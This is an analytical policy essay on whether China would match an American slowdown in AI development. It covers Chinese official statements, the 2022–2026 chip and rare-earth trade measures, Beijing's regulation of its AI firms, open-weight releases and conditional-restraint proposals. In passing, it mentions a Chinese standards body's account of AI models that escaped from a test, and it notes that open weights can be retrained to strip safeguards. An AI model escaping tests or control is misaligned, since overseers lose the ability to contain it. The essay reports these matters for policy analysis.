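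The change of tone could mean that officials had decided overnight not to dismiss the idea. It could also simply reflect Tuesday's question, which invited Guo to talk about risk, and TC260's release of its framework in the meantime, which gave him something to promote. He did not say on either day whether China would slow down if American companies did. He was commenting on an appeal from company executives, which the American government had rejected, so he had no official American offer to answer.

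The Straits Times reported that on September 13 another Chinese official, minister of state security Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models, including Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer systems China depends on most. A government with that fear would have reason to welcome an American slowdown, but also to keep developing its own models for defence. Chen called for stronger AI security but did not call for American restraint.

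### The state broadcaster's two conditions

Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a commentary that attacked Anthropic and set out two principles for AI talks with the United States. According to the Center for American Progress, which quotes a translation of the commentary, many observers took the principles as Beijing's conditions for the talks planned for later that month.

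The first is that the two sides must distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "what is merely technological competition". The second is that the United States must show that any rules apply equally to its own companies. The commentary suggests that Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict model releases and disclose risks.

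The Center for American Progress is hopeful about both. It considers the first a sensible starting point for any serious discussion, and thinks the United States has already done most of what the second requires. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier developers from January 2028. The federal government has also restricted the release of some American models, but not Chinese open-weight models.

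That assessment is generous, because the audits are more than a year away and it is unclear whether the federal government is investigating OpenAI. The administration has also kept its rules for releasing models secret, so Beijing can't easily confirm that they bind American companies.

The first condition could help or hinder a slowdown, depending on who decides what counts as a genuine threat and what counts as competition. If both governments agreed that self-improving AI was a genuine threat, they would have a reason to limit it together. But Chinese negotiators could also treat an American request for limits as competition. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many different ways, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

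The second condition comes closer to conditional restraint than anything else in these statements, because it implies that China might accept rules that the United States had first applied to itself. An American slowdown would seem to satisfy it better than a speech would. However, the commentary is about releasing models and disclosing risks, and it lists what Washington must do but contains no promise of anything in return.

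### The report that Chinese diplomats suggested a pause

The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), published shortly before Trump and Xi met in May, seems to contradict Bessent directly. It states that Chinese diplomats "have floated the idea of 'pausing' AI development". If they had offered a joint pause, it would be hard to defend the claim that China would never accept one.

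The article doesn't name the diplomats or give a date, a place or a full quotation. One possible origin is Zhang Jun's speech to the UN Security Council in July 2023, when he was China's ambassador. He argued that humanity must be able to press the pause button on AI at critical moments. He was calling for the ability to stop AI in an emergency, which is much less than proposing to stop developing it. The diplomats may instead have made a bolder suggestion in private.

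The same article has better evidence from two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. At an event in the US Capitol in late April, they called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI development. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue said. Both are close enough to the government for their views to reach it, but neither was speaking as a diplomat. Their remarks are evidence that people close to the Chinese government support a slowdown, but they don't show that the government has offered one.

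### The fear that a slowdown would lock in the American lead

Many Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior rival, according to Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment arms control expert quoted in The Economist. In the 19th century, stronger powers forced China to sign what the Chinese call the unequal treaties. That history has made officials wary of any deal that might slow their country's development or keep it permanently in second place. Some in China also suspect that American labs use safety as a pretext for controlling the technology, or that requests for safety data are a way to obtain Chinese secrets.

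The worry that a pause would lock in China's lower rank is reasonable for a joint pause, because China would end it as far behind as it began, and still with fewer chips. If the United States paused alone, Chinese developers could gain ground. The lock-in argument is therefore a reason for China to refuse to match a pause, and perhaps to welcome one it didn't have to join.

The objection would be weaker if the two countries agreed on a ceiling, a level of capability that neither would exceed until it met certain safety standards. American developers would reach the ceiling first and wait while Chinese developers caught up. China would no longer have to accept second place, but the United States would have to give up its lead, which Trump refuses to do.

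### Real concern or diplomatic positioning

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks Chinese expressions of concern about AI safety are performative and intended "to make the Americans look bad". The best evidence for his view comes from talks in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent senior security officials and technical experts. China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls, according to people familiar with the meeting.

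Some Chinese academics also describe talk about AI risk as a contest for influence. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre in Beijing, argues that the American emphasis on existential risk makes Silicon Valley companies look like essential partners in controlling AI. It calls China's slogan that AI safety is a global public good "a narrative that challenges Western dominance".

However, positioning doesn't easily explain why the warnings appear in texts for Chinese readers. *Qiushi* is a Chinese-language journal for Party members, so a warning there about human survival would do little to embarrass Americans. The regulators who use the safety framework oversee Chinese companies. If TC260 had mainly wanted to embarrass the United States, it would also have had good reason to name OpenAI in its account of models that escaped from a test, but it did not.

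The Party also has selfish reasons to worry. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Party's hold on power, and that Chinese leaders probably see American labs as the most likely source of such a system. Sincere concern about this would make Beijing want American companies to be more careful, but wouldn't necessarily make it slow down Chinese companies, which it believes it can control.

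Statements alone can't show whether Chinese leaders are seriously worried about AI, because leaders who are only posturing can easily make them too. Suppose an observer thinks worry and posturing are equally likely. If worried leaders would issue warnings like these 90% of the time and posturing ones 60% of the time, the warnings should raise the observer's estimate that the leaders are worried from 50% to only 60%. A government can also fear a technology and still use that fear to bargain for chips.

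The official texts of late 2026 don't change this. The November essay in *Qiushi* didn't call for a slowdown, and its author's views may not be government policy. After meeting Xi that month, Trump announced that they would agree on "joint guardrails". China's own record of the meeting was short and added little detail, according to jacquesthibs. As of the end of November, no known official Chinese text committed the country to matching an American slowdown. The official record also doesn't contain the flat refusal that Bessent predicts, but the United States has never made an offer that would require China to answer.

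## How China has answered American AI and chip policy

The United States has never offered China a slowdown, but since 2022 it has often restricted trade in chips and other goods, and occasionally relaxed those restrictions. China has responded by restricting its own exports and trying to rely less on American technology. It may also have sped up or slowed down its AI development in response. That would be the most useful evidence of how China would react to a slowdown, but it is also the hardest to observe.

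### American steps and Chinese replies

In the last column, "fell short" means that China's response was milder than the American action. These verdicts are rough because nobody can measure a chip ban and a metal licence on the same scale.

| American step | Chinese step | Delay | Did the reply match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: chip controls | Export licences for gallium and germanium | 9 months | Fell short |
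| October 2023: wider chip controls | Export licences for graphite | 3 days | Fell short |
| December 2024: controls on memory and chipmaking equipment | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 1 day | Matched |
| April 2025: 34% tariff | 34% tariff, and export licences for seven rare earths | 2 days | Exceeded |
| May 2025: warning against using Huawei's AI chips | Protests, and perhaps slower rare-earth licensing | Days | Disputed |
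| July 2025: return of Nvidia's H20 chip | Questioned Nvidia and discouraged purchases | About 2 weeks | Rebuffed |
| September 12, 2025: restrictions on 23 Chinese companies | Two trade investigations | 1 day | Fell short |
| September 29, 2025: ownership rule | Its own ownership rule and wider rare-earth controls | 10 days | Matched in form, exceeded in reach |
| November 2025: ownership rule suspended for a year | October controls suspended for a year | Agreed together | Matched |
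| November 9, 2026: suspension extended to January 10 | Suspension extended to January 10 | Same day | Matched |
| November 16, 2026: limits on renting chips abroad | A threat, then another extended suspension | 1 day | Fell short |
| No clear trigger | October 2026: draft controls on 23 AI technologies | Unknown | Unclear |

China answered five of the eight American restrictions in the table with trade measures within ten days. In an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a trade professor who advises China's Commerce Ministry, counts about 20 new American restrictions between the trade talks of mid-September 2025 and October 8. China did not respond separately to most of them.

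China has also become much quicker to retaliate. Its July 2023 announcement of export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, came so long after the American controls that it may instead have been a response to the Netherlands, which had announced its own limits on chipmaking machines only days before.

One reason for the change is that China has since written the laws it needed. Its rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, allow the Commerce Ministry to control foreign products that contain certain Chinese materials or rely on Chinese technology. Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations* traces the idea to similar American rules. China may therefore have responded slowly to the 2022 controls because it lacked the legal tools, and that response is a poor guide to how quickly it would react today.

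### The escalation of 2025

The rare-earth licences of April 2025 gave China its strongest leverage. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. By withholding the metals, it shut down important production lines in the United States and Europe and forced Trump to negotiate, according to Kelly and Hirson in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*.

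In Geneva that May, the two governments cancelled most of the tariffs they had imposed since April, and China agreed to suspend or cancel its other countermeasures. The next day, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. Kelly and Hirson write that Beijing responded by tightening its rare-earth licensing. Cui mentions only protests as China's response, but cites foreign press reports that Washington thought China was slow to resume rare-earth exports. The United States then cut off exports of ethane, chip-design software and aircraft technology to China. Each government could see its own step as a reply to the other's. A deal in London in June relaxed both sides' restrictions.

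The ownership rule of September 29 extended American restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on certain American blacklists. Cui says the rule raised the number of restricted Chinese entities from just over 1,100 to many thousands. On October 9, China announced a 50% ownership rule for its rare-earth controls and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths.

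American officials called China's new export controls an escalation that came "out of the blue", while Cui calls them reciprocal. Their legal form copied American practice, including the claim to control goods made abroad. But the controls also threatened European and Asian manufacturers, so they reached well beyond the dispute with Washington. Many were not due to take effect until November 8 or December 1, which left time to bargain.

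### The truce and its extension

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on October 30, 2025. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year, halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl and dropped its threat of a 100% tariff. China suspended its October controls for a year. According to The Star's *Rare earth curbs, chip probes paused*, the White House said China would also end its investigations of American chip companies and issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, effectively removing its earlier controls. But China may have conceded less than the White House claimed. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that exporters still need a licence for each shipment of the seven rare earths restricted in April 2025.

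The United States and China both renewed their truce on November 9, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the American suspension of the ownership rule to January 10, 2027. China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also suspended its export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

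A week later, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips rented through data centres in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, but only if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19 without settling the dispute over AI chips.

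On November 24, eight days after the American rule, China extended another suspension of export controls, this time to January 27 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). This suspension covers critical minerals, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Beijing may have been saving its retaliation for the negotiations. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, thinks the two sides might bargain right up to the January deadline.

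The truce is the closest example of reciprocal restraint in this record. Both governments suspended previously announced measures for the same period, then renewed the arrangement. But each did so in exchange for the other's suspension, so the truce is evidence of conditional, mutual restraint and provides little evidence of how China would respond if the United States slowed down and asked for nothing. The truce was also much easier to keep than an AI slowdown would be, because each government can read the other's published rules and restore its own within days.

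Kelly and Hirson argue that the truce depends on each side's ability to hurt the other economically, and that both are using the time to become less vulnerable. Weisel (2026), a former American trade negotiator, likewise thinks in *Post U.S.-China Summit* that both governments want to buy time and keep their leverage. In late 2025, Bessent promised to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months. If he succeeds, China will lose much of its leverage during 2027. A joint AI slowdown that depended on the same kind of threat could be just as temporary.

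### China's reluctance to buy Nvidia chips

In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for China. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a back door, a hidden way to access or control it. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, especially for government work.

The Trump administration's decision to resume sales is the closest example in the record of an American concession that China could have reciprocated. However, the administration did so partly to restore supplies of Chinese materials, so Beijing may have felt that it had already given something in return.

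Cui dates the change in the government's attitude to July and August. Beijing had initially hoped Washington would relax its controls, but several American proposals made the chips look like a trap. One bill would have required exported chips to carry tracking systems and a remote shutdown feature. Nvidia reportedly agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from chip sales in China. A leading congressman proposed limiting China to chips slightly better than its own, to keep the country's total computing power below 10% of America's.

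The same thing happened with the stronger H200. By May 2026 the United States had approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The approvals covered up to about 750,000 chips, which would have almost as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Trump said China had turned them down because "they want to develop their own". Fudan University emphasizes the American conditions more. One of them is that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which raises Chinese fears of tampering.

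Beijing seems to have given up computing power in the short term to depend less on the United States, which suggests that it won't take every opportunity to speed up its AI development. The loss was smaller than it looks, because Chinese companies could still rent or smuggle better chips.

### Whether the controls increased Chinese spending on chips

China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before 2022. Its main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. At the same growth rate, the third would have raised about 300 billion yuan, so the actual total was about 15% above the trend.

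That extra money could be a response to the controls, but two earlier rounds are weak evidence of a trend. The United States had also begun restricting Chinese technology companies before the 2019 round, so the trend may already include a reaction to those restrictions. The fund is only one part of Chinese spending, and without the government's plans from before October 2022, nobody can say precisely how much the controls added.

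There is somewhat better evidence that the controls changed the urgency and direction of the effort. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 rules, described China as trying to replace American technology faster. Kelly and Hirson expect the sudden American cut-offs of May and June 2025 to have a similar effect, and note that China's new five-year plan puts more emphasis on controlling key technologies. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. But that share would have risen even if their output had not grown, because American and Chinese restrictions kept foreign chips out.

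### Whether China has changed the speed of its AI development

It is even harder to show that American policy changed the pace of Chinese AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 export controls. ChatGPT gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to build large language models, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from that of the controls.

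The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls and American talk of winning the AI race have helped create that race. It points to DeepSeek's models and Huawei's efforts to rebuild the chip supply chain in China. These examples show that the controls did not stop Chinese developers, but not that the controls made them progress faster.

There is better evidence that China has reacted to American progress. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing, and that Chinese companies set out to build their own versions. If Chinese developers often hurry in response to American advances, an American slowdown would remove one reason to hurry. But companies also copy successful products to make money, and they could keep trying to match Mythos long after American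 developers had stopped advancing.

### The draft controls on AI exports

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, important government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the controls would not cover technology developers have already made public.

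It is unclear whether China's proposed export controls on AI, biomedicine and solar technologies were a response to the United States. The Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). It also says one purpose is to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing malicious software on their own. However, officials had earlier consulted companies about how to keep the West from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Washington had restricted foreign access to some American models earlier in the year, so China may also have been copying an American policy again.

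Whatever the motive, the draft would limit where Chinese AI technology goes but leave companies free to develop it at home as fast as they like. It shows that Beijing will regulate its leading AI companies for the sake of national security. Because the exemptions keep the commercial cost low, the draft is much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept the cost of a slowdown.

### Which episodes suggest fear and which suggest ambition

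China's retaliation in December 2024 and October 2025 best fits the view that it is a rival acting out of fear. In both cases American pressure made China more hostile, as the spiral model predicts. The rush to build Chinese versions of Mythos also fits this view, since a government that fears cyberattacks has reason to want the same tools for its own defence.

If the American account is right, China accepted lower tariffs under the Geneva deal while continuing to hold back rare earths, which would fit an ambitious rival. The reach of the October 2025 controls is another sign of ambition, because China did not need power over European and Asian manufacturers just to answer an American blacklist. However, threatening those manufacturers may have been a way to get Washington's allies to press for a deal.

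Several episodes could reflect either fear or ambition on China's part. China might refuse Nvidia's chips because it fears sabotage, or because it wants its own industry to dominate. Its investment in self-reliance and the draft AI controls are equally ambiguous. A frightened government would be relieved by the truce, while an ambitious one could use it to end its dependence on American chips before making further demands.

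China's mild reply to the November 2026 chip rule doesn't fit the simplest version of the spiral model, because China responded to new pressure with a threat but also renewed a concession. Beijing may have valued the truce more than it resented the rule, or it may only have been waiting for January, when its suspensions are due to expire. If it lets them expire and cites the rule as the reason, the episode will look much more like those of 2024 and 2025.

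## How Chinese regulators and developers behave, including open-weight releases

Bessent's prediction that "the Chinese won't pause" assumes that China is trying to win a race. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher who disagrees. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

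### Whether China is racing toward superintelligence

The Chinese government's published plans support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and public services. The main national plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In its March 2026 Five-Year Plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It also hasn't gathered the country's scarce chips into one project, which a serious state-led attempt at superintelligence would probably require.

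Chinese companies also spend little on AI by American standards. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. When Chan testified, the four largest American builders of data centres planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about $160 billion each on average. But chip controls and a shortage of capital constrain Chinese developers, so their budgets are weak evidence of what they would do without those limits.

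American technology companies have had reasons to exaggerate the AI race with China. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Talk of a race has clearly been useful to these companies, though that doesn't make it false. The Transformer article's writer has also written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their views are not independent.

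The stated aims of Chinese companies are harder to reconcile with his conclusion. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that he puts AGI research ahead of revenue. A state fund for the AI industry joined the $7 billion funding round that DeepSeek closed in June 2026, according to Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026).

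An apparent transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors leaked in July. Nobody has confirmed that it is genuine, but DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because online reports of his remarks had frustrated him. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, published a partial translation. In it, Liang says he wants each DeepSeek model to help build the next one faster, which he calls "the fastest route to AGI". Two months later, the state standards committee TC260 warned of the same self-accelerating process. If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek, which has investment from a state fund, is pursuing that process.

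According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng thinks the United States will keep its lead in capability for now while China drives down the price of AI. He told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent" if DeepSeek got into trouble. ChinaTalk doubts that this is literally true and reads it as a promise to manage money soundly.

This evidence suggests that China's leading AI companies want AGI, while its government mainly wants economic growth. Amadori and colleagues describe two beliefs about AI that help explain the difference. One, the "dominance doctrine", is that the first country to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. The other, the "replacement doctrine", is that AI will do much of the work people do now but won't overturn the existing balance of power. Bessent's warnings fit the dominance doctrine,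 while Beijing's published plans are closer to the replacement doctrine.

A government that thinks this way would give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence. It would have more reason to resist a general slowdown, because its factories and hospitals could use better models. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that staying ahead in an important "normal" technology will seem to justify some of the same actions as a race to superintelligence. China could therefore refuse to slow down even if he is right that it isn't racing to build superintelligence.

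Beijing could also change its mind. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of an AI race takes hold. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is only one person's remark, but it is what the spiral model would predict, and an American slowdown would make it easier for those people to argue for guardrails.

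### How Beijing regulates its own companies

Beijing can restrain its technology companies when it wants to. Between 2020 and 2022 it stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. It also destroyed much of the private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains such crackdowns as part of a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind.

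| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Looser rules |
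| Since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek R1 | Weak | Closer oversight, with a push to use AI widely |

The crackdown is weaker evidence of willingness to slow AI than it looks, because many in the Party believed that China had already caught up and so didn't expect strict rules to slow progress much. When control and progress conflicted in 2023, the government mostly chose progress. That April, the internet regulator proposed requiring AI developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and their models' answers, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the regulator softened the final version in July. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat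 to security."

Even China's strict rules dealt mostly with content. The government wrote its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and its 2023 rules on deepfakes largely to protect the Party's control over information. Providers of generative AI must register their services, and they registered 238 in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Officials who audit the models concentrate on how they answer politically sensitive questions. None of this limits how fast a company trains a stronger model, but it has given regulators practice in dealing with AI companies and judging what is technically feasible, which would help them enforce a slowdown if Beijing decided on one.

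A comprehensive law could go further than the existing rules on content and registration. In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, and in a July 2026 speech Xi called for laws to keep AI under human control. Such a law might require safety tests before a company trains or releases a powerful model. It might instead extend the existing rules without affecting the pace of development.

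Since DeepSeek released R1, officials have watched the company more closely. Provincial authorities reportedly screen its potential investors, and some employees have handed in their passports because they may know state secrets. The authorities have also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an AI race is under way, partly because they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The measures at DeepSeek are much milder, but they are a step in the same direction.

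If the cycle continues, an American slowdown might make Beijing stricter with its own companies, because Chinese models would be catching up and leaders would feel more confident. Bessent expects nearly the opposite, since he thinks Beijing is willing to discuss guardrails because it is behind. But the cycle may no longer be a reliable guide. Singer and Sheehan point out that technological confidence and the economy have moved in opposite directions since early 2025, for the first time since 2017. The earlier turns are also hard to interpret, because ChatGPT, the American chip controls and a severe economic slump all reached China in late 2022, and any of them could have caused the looser rules that followed.

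### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Chinese developers have less compute than American ones, and Chan argues that many compete for users instead. Open weights make their models free to download and easy to adapt. People have downloaded Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones. The American company Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. Price is part of the appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that businesses worldwide were increasingly questioning the cost of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out.

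A company can earn money from a model it gives away, because most businesses would rather pay to use a large model on someone else's servers than run it themselves. These customers are DeepSeek's biggest source of revenue, according to ChinaTalk. In the leaked transcript, Liang suggested that they might bring in a few hundred million dollars in 2026. Open releases also bring companies prestige at home. When Moonshot launched K3, the Beijing government publicised it as the world's largest open-source model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

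Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The company also released a technical report and three of its tools for training models (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

Moonshot's licence for K3 is stricter than its licence for the previous model, K2. Moonshot asked large commercial users of K2 only to display the model's name. Any company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement before it can use K3 commercially. Seven providers were already selling access to K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights.

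Moonshot has limited who may profit from K3 but still lets anyone download it. DeepSeek also seems committed to openness. Its founder, Liang, told investors that it would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Government policy also leans toward openness, since the draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology that is already public.

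Both companies have reasons to hold models back in future. American developers earn far more by keeping their weights private, and DeepSeek plans to sell shares to the public. Liang also said, according to the transcript, that the first purpose of a DeepSeek model is to be useful to DeepSeek. A company with that priority might use its best model for months before publishing it, even if it eventually published every model.

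### What open weights mean for a slowdown

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In summer 2026 the US government withdrew two of Anthropic's models from use. It could do so because Anthropic ran them on servers it controlled. The Chinese government could not do the same with K3, whose weights are public. Other developers could also keep improving K3 during a pause, much as Moonshot did when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. An agreement that banned only new models trained from scratch would still allow this.

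Beijing could limit releases without slowing development. If it told companies to stop publishing weights, fewer people could misuse Chinese models, and American officials might see this as restraint. But the companies could keep training at full speed and use the results themselves, in which case China would not have reciprocated an American slowdown.

Open releases also let other countries follow Chinese progress. American and British government testers have examined several Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot's K3, and Moonshot's technical report describes how it built the model. If Chinese companies kept publishing at the usual rate during an American pause, Washington could judge roughly whether they were slowing down. The releases would show only the minimum of what a company can do, since it may have a better model that it hasn't released.

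American officials may have to choose between limiting access to powerful Chinese models and tracking China's progress. If they persuaded Beijing to stop open-weight releases, they would keep those models away from criminals and hostile groups, but they would lose one of their best sources of information on Chinese progress just when they needed to know whether China was matching their restraint. Inspections could replace some of that information, but only if Beijing agreed to them.

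Washington would also struggle to present such a request as a common American position. In July 2026, Microsoft organised a public letter defending open weights, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open ones let many more people find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did not sign and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but said it had never advocated banning open-weight models.

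Open weights give other countries a way around any agreement between Washington and Beijing. Developers from Japan to Africa already build on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, as Chan told the committee. During a joint pause, they could keep adapting the last Chinese models released before it. Most would lack the compute to go far beyond those models, but they would start close to the frontier without having paid to reach it.

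### Safety practice at Chinese developers

Around the time of R1's release, 16 companies in China announced safety commitments much like those that companies from around the world had made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. A few weeks later, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible.

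The companies' promises are weak evidence of how carefully they test their models. Official audits focus on political answers, which have little to do with whether a model could help with a cyberattack or escape human control. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors. Although people don't usually dwell on risk at fundraising meetings, these investors were funding a company whose main purpose is to build AGI.

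Precautions before release matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and add protections later. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards without the developer knowing. The American and British tests of K3's hacking ability therefore show roughly what an attacker could get from it.

Chinese companies used to have wide freedom to set their own policies on frontier safety. Singer and Sheehan think these companies may now hesitate to depart from the Party's unwritten expectations. If so, a Chinese developer would be unlikely to match an American slowdown unless officials had signalled approval, and such a signal might lead several companies to slow down at once.

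These companies could survive a pause. In The Low Down's translated transcript, Liang said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its existing models. He was imagining a technical dead end, and a government order to stop might be less welcome. He also said that the main gap in the later stages of training was high-quality labelled data, which takes time more than money or chips to produce. He expected Chinese developers to handle that problem fairly well within a year. A one-year American pause that China didn't join would give them that time while American models did not improve.

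## Proposals for conditional restraint and the 2026 talks

Under a conditional offer, American developers would return to full speed if China did not join, so Chinese developers would not get a year to advance while their American rivals held back. For the offer to work, the two governments would have to agree on what starts the slowdown, what each side gives up, how each checks on the other, who moves first and how either can leave.

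Suppose the United States orders its AI developers to work at half speed for three months, and promises to continue if China sets similar limits and admits inspectors by then. If China carries on at full speed, the United States loses 1.5 months of its lead, which is a quarter of a six-month lead or half of a three-month one. If the United States instead waits until China agrees to start on the same day, it loses none of its lead if China refuses, but AI keeps advancing at full speed while they negotiate.

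The rules for leaving involve a similar trade-off. If each side must give three months' notice, neither can openly abandon the slowdown without warning. But if China cheated and the United States stayed at half speed through its own notice period, it would lose another 1.5 months. A right to resume full speed at once on evidence of cheating would avoid that loss, though the two sides might then argue about the evidence.

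### What would start a slowdown

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. By that evening, about 10% of Anthropic employees and 3% of OpenAI employees had signed. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, Axios reports.

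The letter specifies no trigger or limits. Fortune (2026) suggests that the signatories may have kept the wording vague because of the Trump administration's approach to AI. The vague wording also let people with different aims sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed opposes stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

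The Center for American Progress proposed that Washington and Beijing agree in advance on what counts as a "genuine security threat", a phrase from the conditions in Chinese state media, and treat such a threat as a reason to slow down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) sets its slowdown scenario after a "warning shot", an accident that frightens people without destroying much.

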